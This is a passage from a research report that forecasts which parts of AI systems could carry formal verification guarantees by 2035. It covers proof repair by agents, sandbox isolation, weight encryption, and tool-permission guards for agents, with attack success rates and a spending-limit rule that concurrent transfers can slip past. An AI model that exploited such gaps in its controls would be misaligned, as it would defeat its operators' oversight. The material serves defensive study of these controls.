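Software changes constantly, and a small edit can break a large proof. The xv6 proof is especially fragile because it concerns the compiled program, where any edit can change the instructions or their addresses. Few people would want to repair 1.6 million lines after every edit, but agents fixed the proofs within several hours each time. Fast repair may matter as much as the lower initial cost, since companies can't rely on a proof that is always out of date.

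Agents can also use proofs to make changes safer. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents looked for faster versions of existing programs and had to prove each one equivalent to the original. Some of the verified improvements reordered the computation or removed intermediate steps. A company that wanted exactly the old behaviour could install such a version without worrying that the agent had broken something.

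### Models that prove each answer

A model can prove individual answers instead of writing verified programs. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a checking program that it is right. They tested the idea on a small transformer that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

For 84 and 60, the answer is 12. The model can prove this by also supplying the numbers 3 and −4. The checker confirms that 12 divides both numbers and that

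3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12.

Any number that divides both 84 and 60 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 12. Therefore, no common divisor can be larger than 12.

A wrong answer can't pass this check, whatever the model's size or training. But in the general method, where the checker may query the model over several rounds, a wrong answer has a small chance of passing. Training affects only how often the model proves a right answer, and that rate is an average over inputs like those in training. The user can ignore any answer without a proof.

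This gives a guarantee about a neural network's answers without proving anything about its weights. It suits mathematics, scheduling and code with a good specification, but not medical advice or conversation, where there is no precise definition of a correct answer to check against.

### Do cheaper proofs help with neural networks?

A program usually works for a reason that its programmer could explain, and the proof turns that reason into invariants and lemmas. AI has made writing them much less work. But a trained network may have no compact explanation for why it works. Even in tiny transformers, Gross and colleagues found that apparently random noise in the weights made short proofs much less precise.

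However intelligent the AI, there are also probably some ReLU networks that meet their requirements but have no proof short enough for anyone to write. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so if every network that meets its requirement had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the network's size, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal. Most computer scientists doubt that they are. The networks people actually train might be easier to verify.

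AI could help by writing better verifiers. The best example so far is Vibecheck, the AI-built runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, but it hit the same limits as the winner.

Designing networks that are easier to verify may be more promising. Agents already do something similar with ordinary software. In five of the Vero tests, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions but only 201 for the originals. For networks, robust training made the navigation controller in ARCH-COMP much faster to verify. But people devised that training method, and there seems to be no published case yet of AI designing a large network that is both accurate and much easier to verify.

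Retraining can also make a proof about a neural network hard to reuse. When a programmer edits one function, most of the reasons the program works stay the same, so an agent can reuse most of the proof. Retraining a network can change every weight at once, so the verifier has to start again for each new version unless the proof relies on some structure that survives retraining.

Researchers could test whether AI can extend verification to larger networks by giving agents a series of similar networks, each twice as wide as the last, and asking them to write a better verifier. They would keep the hardware and the property fixed and use a separate program to check the proofs. Suppose the computation needed by today's best verifier grows eightfold with each doubling in width. A new verifier that was ten times faster but scaled the same way could handle networks only about twice as wide in the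 same time. If the new verifier's computation merely doubled each time, then after ten doublings it would need about a millionth as much as today's best, assuming both needed the same amount for the first network.

A similar test could measure whether AI can design verifiable networks. The most accurate of Kaulen's image classifiers had 85 percent accuracy but only 60 percent provable robustness. An agent could try to design a network with 90 percent accuracy and 85 percent provable robustness on the same images and input changes. It would then have to repeat this with harder images and with networks ten and a hundred times larger. If the gap between accuracy and provable robustness widened again at each size, AI would have improved small networks without bringing proofs about frontier models much closer.

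## Which components could carry formal guarantees by 2035

AI agents have made proofs about ordinary software much cheaper, and most of an advanced AI system outside the model itself is ordinary software or hardware. The table estimates, for each part, how likely it is that a leading developer or operator will rely on a formal guarantee in production by the end of 2035. The probabilities are this report's own estimates. A guarantee counts only if it meets four conditions:

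1. One of the ten or so leading AI developers, or a major operator such as a cloud provider, airline or grid company, uses the part in or around an advanced AI system. (For physical controllers, any controller trained by machine learning counts.)
2. A computer has checked the proof.
3. The proof covers what actually runs, or its source code. A proof about a separate design doesn't count unless another proof links the design to the code.
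4. The company's published safety or security documents depend on the guarantee, so it would have to revise them if someone found a hole in the proof.

| Part | Property | What exists in 2026 | Main obstacle | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation kernels and sandboxes | Code in one virtual machine can't read or change another's private data | Amazon's cloud runs a partly verified isolation layer | Devices, timing leaks and AI accelerators | 95% |
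| Encryption of weights | The code follows its standard and doesn't reveal keys through timing | Major software includes verified cryptographic code | The weights must be decrypted to run | 95% |
| Tool permissions | No tool call runs unless the written policy allows it | Amazon checks agents' calls with a language whose design is verified | Linking the proofs to the running code; rules about sequences | 90% |
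| AI-written code in critical systems | The program meets its specification on every input | Agents have verified cryptography and a small kernel | Good specifications | 90% |
| Chips | Arithmetic circuits give the specified result for all inputs | Routine for some processors | Chip makers publish little about their proofs | 90% |
| Small physical controllers with backups | The machine stays in a stated safe region, whatever the network does | Proofs for small research systems | Certification and accurate models | 60% |
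| Inference code | The running program agrees with a reference version of the model | Verified compilers for ordinary processors | Closed, fast-changing accelerator software | 45% |
| Plans in well-modelled domains | A plan keeps a grid within its limits for all listed demands and faults | Research projects and simulation | Nonlinear equations and slow adoption | 40% |
| Small neural filters | No rewording within a stated set gets a blocked text through | Proofs about tiny text classifiers | Defining harmful text and its rewordings | 10% |
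| The main model's weights | The model never gives serious help with a stated harm | Nothing close | Specification, scale and loose bounds | 2% |

### The basis for the estimates

Verified software has taken from a few months to 17 years to go from a first proof to routine use. Researchers completed the main proof of the seL4 kernel in 2009, and a major cloud provider made a verified isolation layer generally available in 2026. CompCert, the verified C compiler, took about a decade to go from its first proofs to use on control software for emergency generators in nuclear plants. But Firefox included verified code from the HACL* cryptographic library in 2017, the same year researchers presented it.

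The Firefox developers had exact cryptographic standards to work from and could replace one function without changing the rest of the browser. Components that share these advantages get high estimates in the table. Neural network verifiers have neither, and nine years after Reluplex no leading AI developer seems to rely on one in production.

The end of 2035 is nine years away, about as long as CompCert needed, and AI now does much of the proving. AI will probably help less with certification, purchasing and agreeing on what to prove, so the estimates assume that these speed up only modestly. Ammann similarly allows for uncertainty in ARIA's plan, treating the pace of AI progress as hard to forecast and regularly revising what counts as ambitious.

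The estimates depend little on the trend in network size. If the largest networks in verifiers' tests resumed growing at their pre-2022 rate, they would reach a trillion parameters in about five years, but the proofs would still cover only slight changes to single inputs.

No published forecast or expert survey seems to cover these components individually. The closest substitutes are a few predictions by individuals, and none fits well. Kleppmann's 2025 prediction about AI-written code has no target date, Christiano's 10 percent forecast for the Alignment Research Center is about estimates rather than proofs, and Hatfield-Dodds's bet is about a single mechanical lock.

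### Isolation and encryption

A hypervisor is the program that lets several virtual machines share one computer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has moved the most sensitive part of its hypervisor into a small component called the Nitro Isolation Engine. This component controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, so the rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' data only through it. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine runs on all machines with AWS's Graviton5 processors.

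*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes about 330,000 lines of models and proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle. The confidentiality proof shows that if two runs differ only in one customer's private data, everyone else observes the same thing in both, apart from information the specification allows the system to release. A separate proof shows that operations on one virtual machine don't alter the private state of another.

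The proofs cover the main operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. They do not yet cover the management of attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which signals a virtual machine when a device needs attention. They also depend on the Rust compiler and the hardware working correctly. AWS plans to extend the proofs and let third parties inspect them.

A leading AI developer may already depend on this component. Meta (2026) announced in April that it would use tens of millions of Graviton cores and run its AI agent work on Graviton5. The announcement doesn't mention the proofs, so it doesn't meet the fourth condition. Graviton chips are also general-purpose processors, which run agents' tools and code, while large models mostly run on accelerators. Anthropic, for example, has deployed over a million of AWS's Trainium2 accelerators, according to The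 Next Web's *Meta signs multibillion-dollar deal for Amazon Graviton5 chips*. Verified isolation will therefore probably protect agents' sandboxes before it protects the machines that hold model weights.

The estimate for encryption is the same, but it applies only to proofs that the code follows the standard. Nobody has proved that the standard itself is unbreakable. Verified cryptographic code is already widely used, and developers can adopt it without changing anything else.

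Protecting weights while a model runs is harder, because the chip needs them decrypted. One approach is to release the decryption key only to a machine that can show which software it is running, a check called attestation. AWS added attestation for its ordinary cloud machines in 2025 (AWS, 2026). A full guarantee would require a proof that only approved software gets the key and that this software never sends the weights anywhere else. There is about a 40 percent chance that a leading developer will rely on such a proof by 2035. An employee who can approve new software could still get around this protection.

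### Permission to use tools

An AI agent can move money or delete a file only by writing a request that ordinary software carries out. A checkpoint between the agent and that software can therefore enforce rules without any proof about the model.

AWS sells a checkpoint that blocks every request its rules don't allow. Customers write the rules in Cedar, a language with no loops and no memory of earlier requests. These restrictions make it possible to turn any set of rules into a mathematical formula and compare it with the formula for another set.

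Suppose a shop lets an agent apply bulk discounts to orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An engineer then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The agent can now discount an order of 73 limited-edition items, even though the edit looks like an extra restriction. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that an analysis tool can check whether the new rules allow any request that the old ones blocked. The tool covers all possible requests, so it would catch this change even if nobody had thought to test an order of 73 items, but it can't determine whether the shop wanted it.

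Cedar itself doesn't yet meet the third condition. Hicks explains in *Cedar* that the developers prove properties of a model of the language, written first in Dafny and later in Lean, and run millions of random tests to check that the actual Rust program agrees with the model. The tests are good evidence of agreement, but they don't prove it. AI agents have already verified programs that are probably larger than this one, so closing the gap seems to depend mainly on whether the developers make it a priority.

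Rules about sequences of actions are harder. A company might want to limit an agent to $5,000 of transfers a day, or stop it emailing outsiders after it has read confidential files. AWS released a second language, Dogwood, for rules like these. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes how easy it is to write a spending limit that counts only completed transfers. An agent can then request three transfers of $2,000 at once, and all three will pass because none has finished. Counting requests instead would block the third. Cedar's analysis tools don't work on Dogwood's rules about past events, so at present customers have to find such mistakes in other ways.

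Proofs can also cover rules about sequences of events. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote a guard in Lean whose rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. They proved that, for every policy and history, the guard allows a call only if the policy's mathematical definition permits it. The guard refuses calls when data is missing or malformed.

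The tests of the guard covered five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In simulated customer service, the unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and the guarded agents carried out none. Agents completed 70.9 percent of tasks when the guard's refusals came with an explanation and 72.7 percent without a guard, a difference that was not significant.

The loss of usefulness was much greater in a second test, where the agents were allowed to read data but not change it. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9 percent of the time instead of 57.9 percent, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent because many of those tasks required changes. A company that wants useful agents has to grant more permissions, and each one also increases what an attacker could do.

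The proof depends on the data the guard receives and on every call going through it. It also covers only the formal policy. In the customer service test, the researchers wrote 45 rules for 43 tools, but these captured only the instructions that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model acting as judge thought that 6.5 percent of the guarded runs still broke the original English policy, down from 9.7 percent. (The judge was one of the models in the test, so these figures are approximate.)

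Companies will probably use AI to translate their instructions for agents into formal rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into the policy language Cedar, with automatic checks on each draft. Such checks can find contradictions and references to tools that don't exist. A missing rule is harder to find, because the remaining rules can be consistent without it.

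The estimate for tool permissions is 90 percent because the product exists, the proof is small and companies have an immediate reason to control what agents do. The remaining 10 percent is mostly the chance that companies settle for verified designs and well-tested code.

The estimate for AI-written code in critical systems rests on similar reasons. Cryptographic libraries, file readers and network controls have clear enough specifications, and attackers who use AI have made bugs in them more damaging. The estimate would be far lower for a guarantee covering all of a large company's AI-written code, since most of it will never have a full specification.

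### Chips and the code that runs the model

Chip makers have had strong reasons to prove that their arithmetic circuits are correct since 1994, when a division error in Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost the company $475 million. By 2009, Intel had replaced some testing of the arithmetic circuits in its Core i7 processors with formal verification. The same methods suit AI accelerators, which consist largely of simpler arithmetic circuits repeated many times. The main doubt is whether AI developers will ever refer to such proofs in their public documents.

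A guarantee that a whole accelerator carries out its instructions as documented is much less likely, at about 15 percent. It would have to cover memory, the links between chips and the many operations in progress at once. Google engineers reported in 2021 that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes computed wrong answers, and a proof about the design would not detect these faulty cores.

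A lot of software sits between the trained weights and the chip. Engineers convert the weights to a compact number format, and a compiler then merges and reorders operations so the model runs faster. Mistakes here can be hard to notice because the model still writes fluent text. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a compiler bug had sometimes made Claude drop the most probable next token.

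A simple specification might require the running program to stay within some distance of the ideal network, but the proven limit could be far too loose to be useful, even if the real error is tiny, because worst-case rounding limits grow quickly. Adding 10,000 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic can cause an error of up to about 0.06 percent of the sum of their absolute values, and each of a hundred layers can enlarge the errors from the layer before.

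A more practical approach would be de Moura's shortcut of proving exact agreement with a slow reference program that fixes the number format and the order of every addition. There is about an 80 percent chance that a leading developer does this for single operations, such as one matrix multiplication routine. The table's 45 percent is the chance that one does it for every operation in a production model. That would require a formal description of the accelerator, which its maker may not want to publish. Developers would also have to accept some loss of speed where the fastest method adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

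Aviation might create some demand for such proofs. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in which it asks developers to show that a trained model keeps its required properties after being converted for use in an aircraft. EASA expects them to need specific verification methods for this and gives formal methods as an example. But it has no specific guidance yet for graphics processors, whose timing and internal interference are hard to predict, so the first proofs will probably cover small networks on simpler chips.

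### Controllers, plans and filters

For a small physical controller, the easiest guarantee covers only the monitor and the backup controller, though Ammann describes the goal as certifying both together with the main controller. Researchers can supply the necessary models for many drones, pumps and warehouse robots. Regulation may take longer than the mathematics, especially in aviation, but warehouse operators could adopt these guarantees sooner because their robots can usually just stop.

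A plan for an electricity grid is easier to check than a controller, because the plan is fixed before anyone acts on it. Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts and a plan puts 80 on it. Demand in two nearby towns could each be up to 15 megawatts higher than forecast, and half of any extra power would have to cross this line. In a simplified grid where flows simply add up, the highest possible flow is

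80 + 15/2 + 15/2 = 95 megawatts,

so the plan is safe for every combination of demands within the forecast range. Real grids have nonlinear equations, so the bounds take more work and may be looser. The 2025 neural network verification competition included a benchmark on power flow, but that tests networks that approximate the calculation, and operators would still need a proof about the actual equations.

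It also matters which faults are covered. Operators usually make sure a grid can survive the loss of any one component. With 1,000 components that means 1,000 cases, but there are about 500,000 ways to lose two and 166 million ways to lose three. AI could make it practical to cover more of these cases. A grid company's control room can already reject a plan, so the company can try the method without trusting it. The estimate is only 40 percent because grid companies are cautious and many could decide that faster simulation is good enough.

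Some neural filters are small enough for today's verifiers, but they get a low estimate because the proofs cover only slight changes to the input, and an attacker can rewrite a whole sentence. By contrast, a filter that blocks exact patterns, such as passwords or strings that look like card numbers, is ordinary software, and the chance that a leading developer relies on a verified one is about 75 percent.

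The main model's weights have an estimated 2 percent chance of carrying a formal guarantee by 2035. Someone would have to define serious harm precisely enough for a proof, cover every prompt that users could write, and compute useful bounds for a network thousands of times larger than any that verifiers handle now. A surprising advance in neural network theory might solve the last two problems, but it would have to come early enough for a company to adopt the method before 2036. The company would then need a new proof for each new model.

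### What regulators ask for

Aviation is one of the industries most used to requiring strong evidence about software, so its rules for machine learning are a good test of whether law will create a market for proofs. So far EASA welcomes proofs but rarely expects them. In its 2024 guidance, it calls formal methods "promising" for showing that a network is robust, though it says current research seems limited to "local evaluations", meaning proofs around particular inputs. It also asks for an upper bound on how much worse a model could perform on new data than in development, but acknowledges that the known bounds for neural networks are often too loose.

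In a 2023 project, EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a real product, a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last, for use in maintenance on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods could help to show that the network was stable, robust and behaved as intended, but that the tools need to scale better.

More recent documents do not go much further. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it wants about AI systems. The list includes robustness testing, control of training data and monitoring in operation, but not proof. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, from the same year, found no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. A developer who pays for a proof therefore can't be sure how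 much testing it will replace.

EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning to its guidance only recently, in a draft that was open for comment until August. ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, was due in 2026, but according to The Air Current its first version will cover only models that learned from labelled examples and no longer change. EASA also rejects systems that keep learning in operation. These limits are the main reason the estimate for controllers isn't higher.

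The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored a study of a hypothetical system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the centre line after landing. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, assumed that a failure could be catastrophic and warned that existing standards may not be adequate. They wrote some requirements in a formal language, but their case for safety is a structured argument combining many kinds of evidence. The study isn't official policy.

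Laws on frontier AI require even less proof. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but neither law requires formal proofs. The estimates therefore assume that companies will mostly adopt proofs to prevent expensive attacks and win security-conscious customers. These incentives favour proofs about isolation, encryption and permissions, but give companies little reason to pursue proofs about a model's behaviour.

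### How different futures would change the estimates

The overall estimates are averages over many possible futures. The next table shows how the estimates for five components would change under particular conditions. The estimates for the other five would stay above 85 percent in each case.

| Part | Overall | AI research speeds up greatly | Developers redesign models for verification | An agreement slows development |
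|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small controllers with backups | 60% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Inference code | 45% | 60% | 70% | 55% |
| Plans in well-modelled domains | 40% | 55% | 45% | 40% |
| Small neural filters | 10% | 15% | 30% | 12% |
| The main model's weights | 2% | 4% | 10% | 3% |

If AI research speeds up greatly, agents could write most of the missing proofs and build better models of grids and machines. But developers would also replace their models more often, so proofs about weights would go out of date sooner. Regulators and grid companies might not move much faster than they do now, and some developers might skip verification to stay ahead of competitors.

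Redesigned architectures would help most where the proof depends on the network. Developers could avoid operations that are hard to bound, fix the order of arithmetic, or build a model from smaller networks with precise roles. So far such changes have greatly reduced accuracy, as they did in the transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained. Even a redesign that preserved accuracy would not solve the problem of defining harm, so the estimate for the main model's weights rises only to 10 percent.

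An agreement to slow development would give researchers more time with each generation of models. It could also create new demand for proofs, because governments would want to know what rival data centres were running, and verified inference code and hardware could help them find out. On the other hand, researchers would have less capable AI to help with the proofs, and developers would feel less commercial pressure to deploy agents in risky settings.

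### Signs to watch

By the end of 2028, AWS could extend its isolation proofs to devices and interrupts, and keep them valid as the software changes. If it instead let the proofs lapse, that would suggest customers didn't value them, and the estimate for isolation should fall to about 85 percent.

ARIA's programme ends in 2027, so by then its attack teams should have reported whether AI-verified network software withstood their attacks. Ammann is also considering another call for applications in 2027. If that call covered power grids or medical devices, it would suggest the tools had begun to work beyond software.

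For inference code, the most useful sign would be a machine-checked proof that every operation of a small open-weight language model, running on a real accelerator, agrees with a reference program. The estimate should rise from 45 percent to about 65 percent if someone achieves this by 2028, and fall to about 35 percent if nobody does.

The final versions of ED-324 and EASA's guidance also matter, because companies would have a reason to pay for proofs if either document let a proof replace a stated amount of testing.

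By 2030, a regulator should have approved a product that pairs a controller trained by reinforcement learning with a formally verified monitor and backup. If so, the estimate for controllers should rise to about 85 percent. If no regulated industry has such a product, it should fall to about 35 percent. By the same date, a grid company should have run an AI planner with proof checks alongside its existing system for a year. If one has, the estimate for plans should rise to about 65 percent, and otherwise it should fall to about 20 percent.

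For language models, the sign to watch for is a proof about an ordinary transformer with a dozen layers that covers every replacement of up to three tokens in a long prompt. If this arrived by 2030, the estimate for neural filters should rise to about 35 percent, but the estimate for the main model's weights should rise only to about 6 percent because an attacker can change far more than three tokens.
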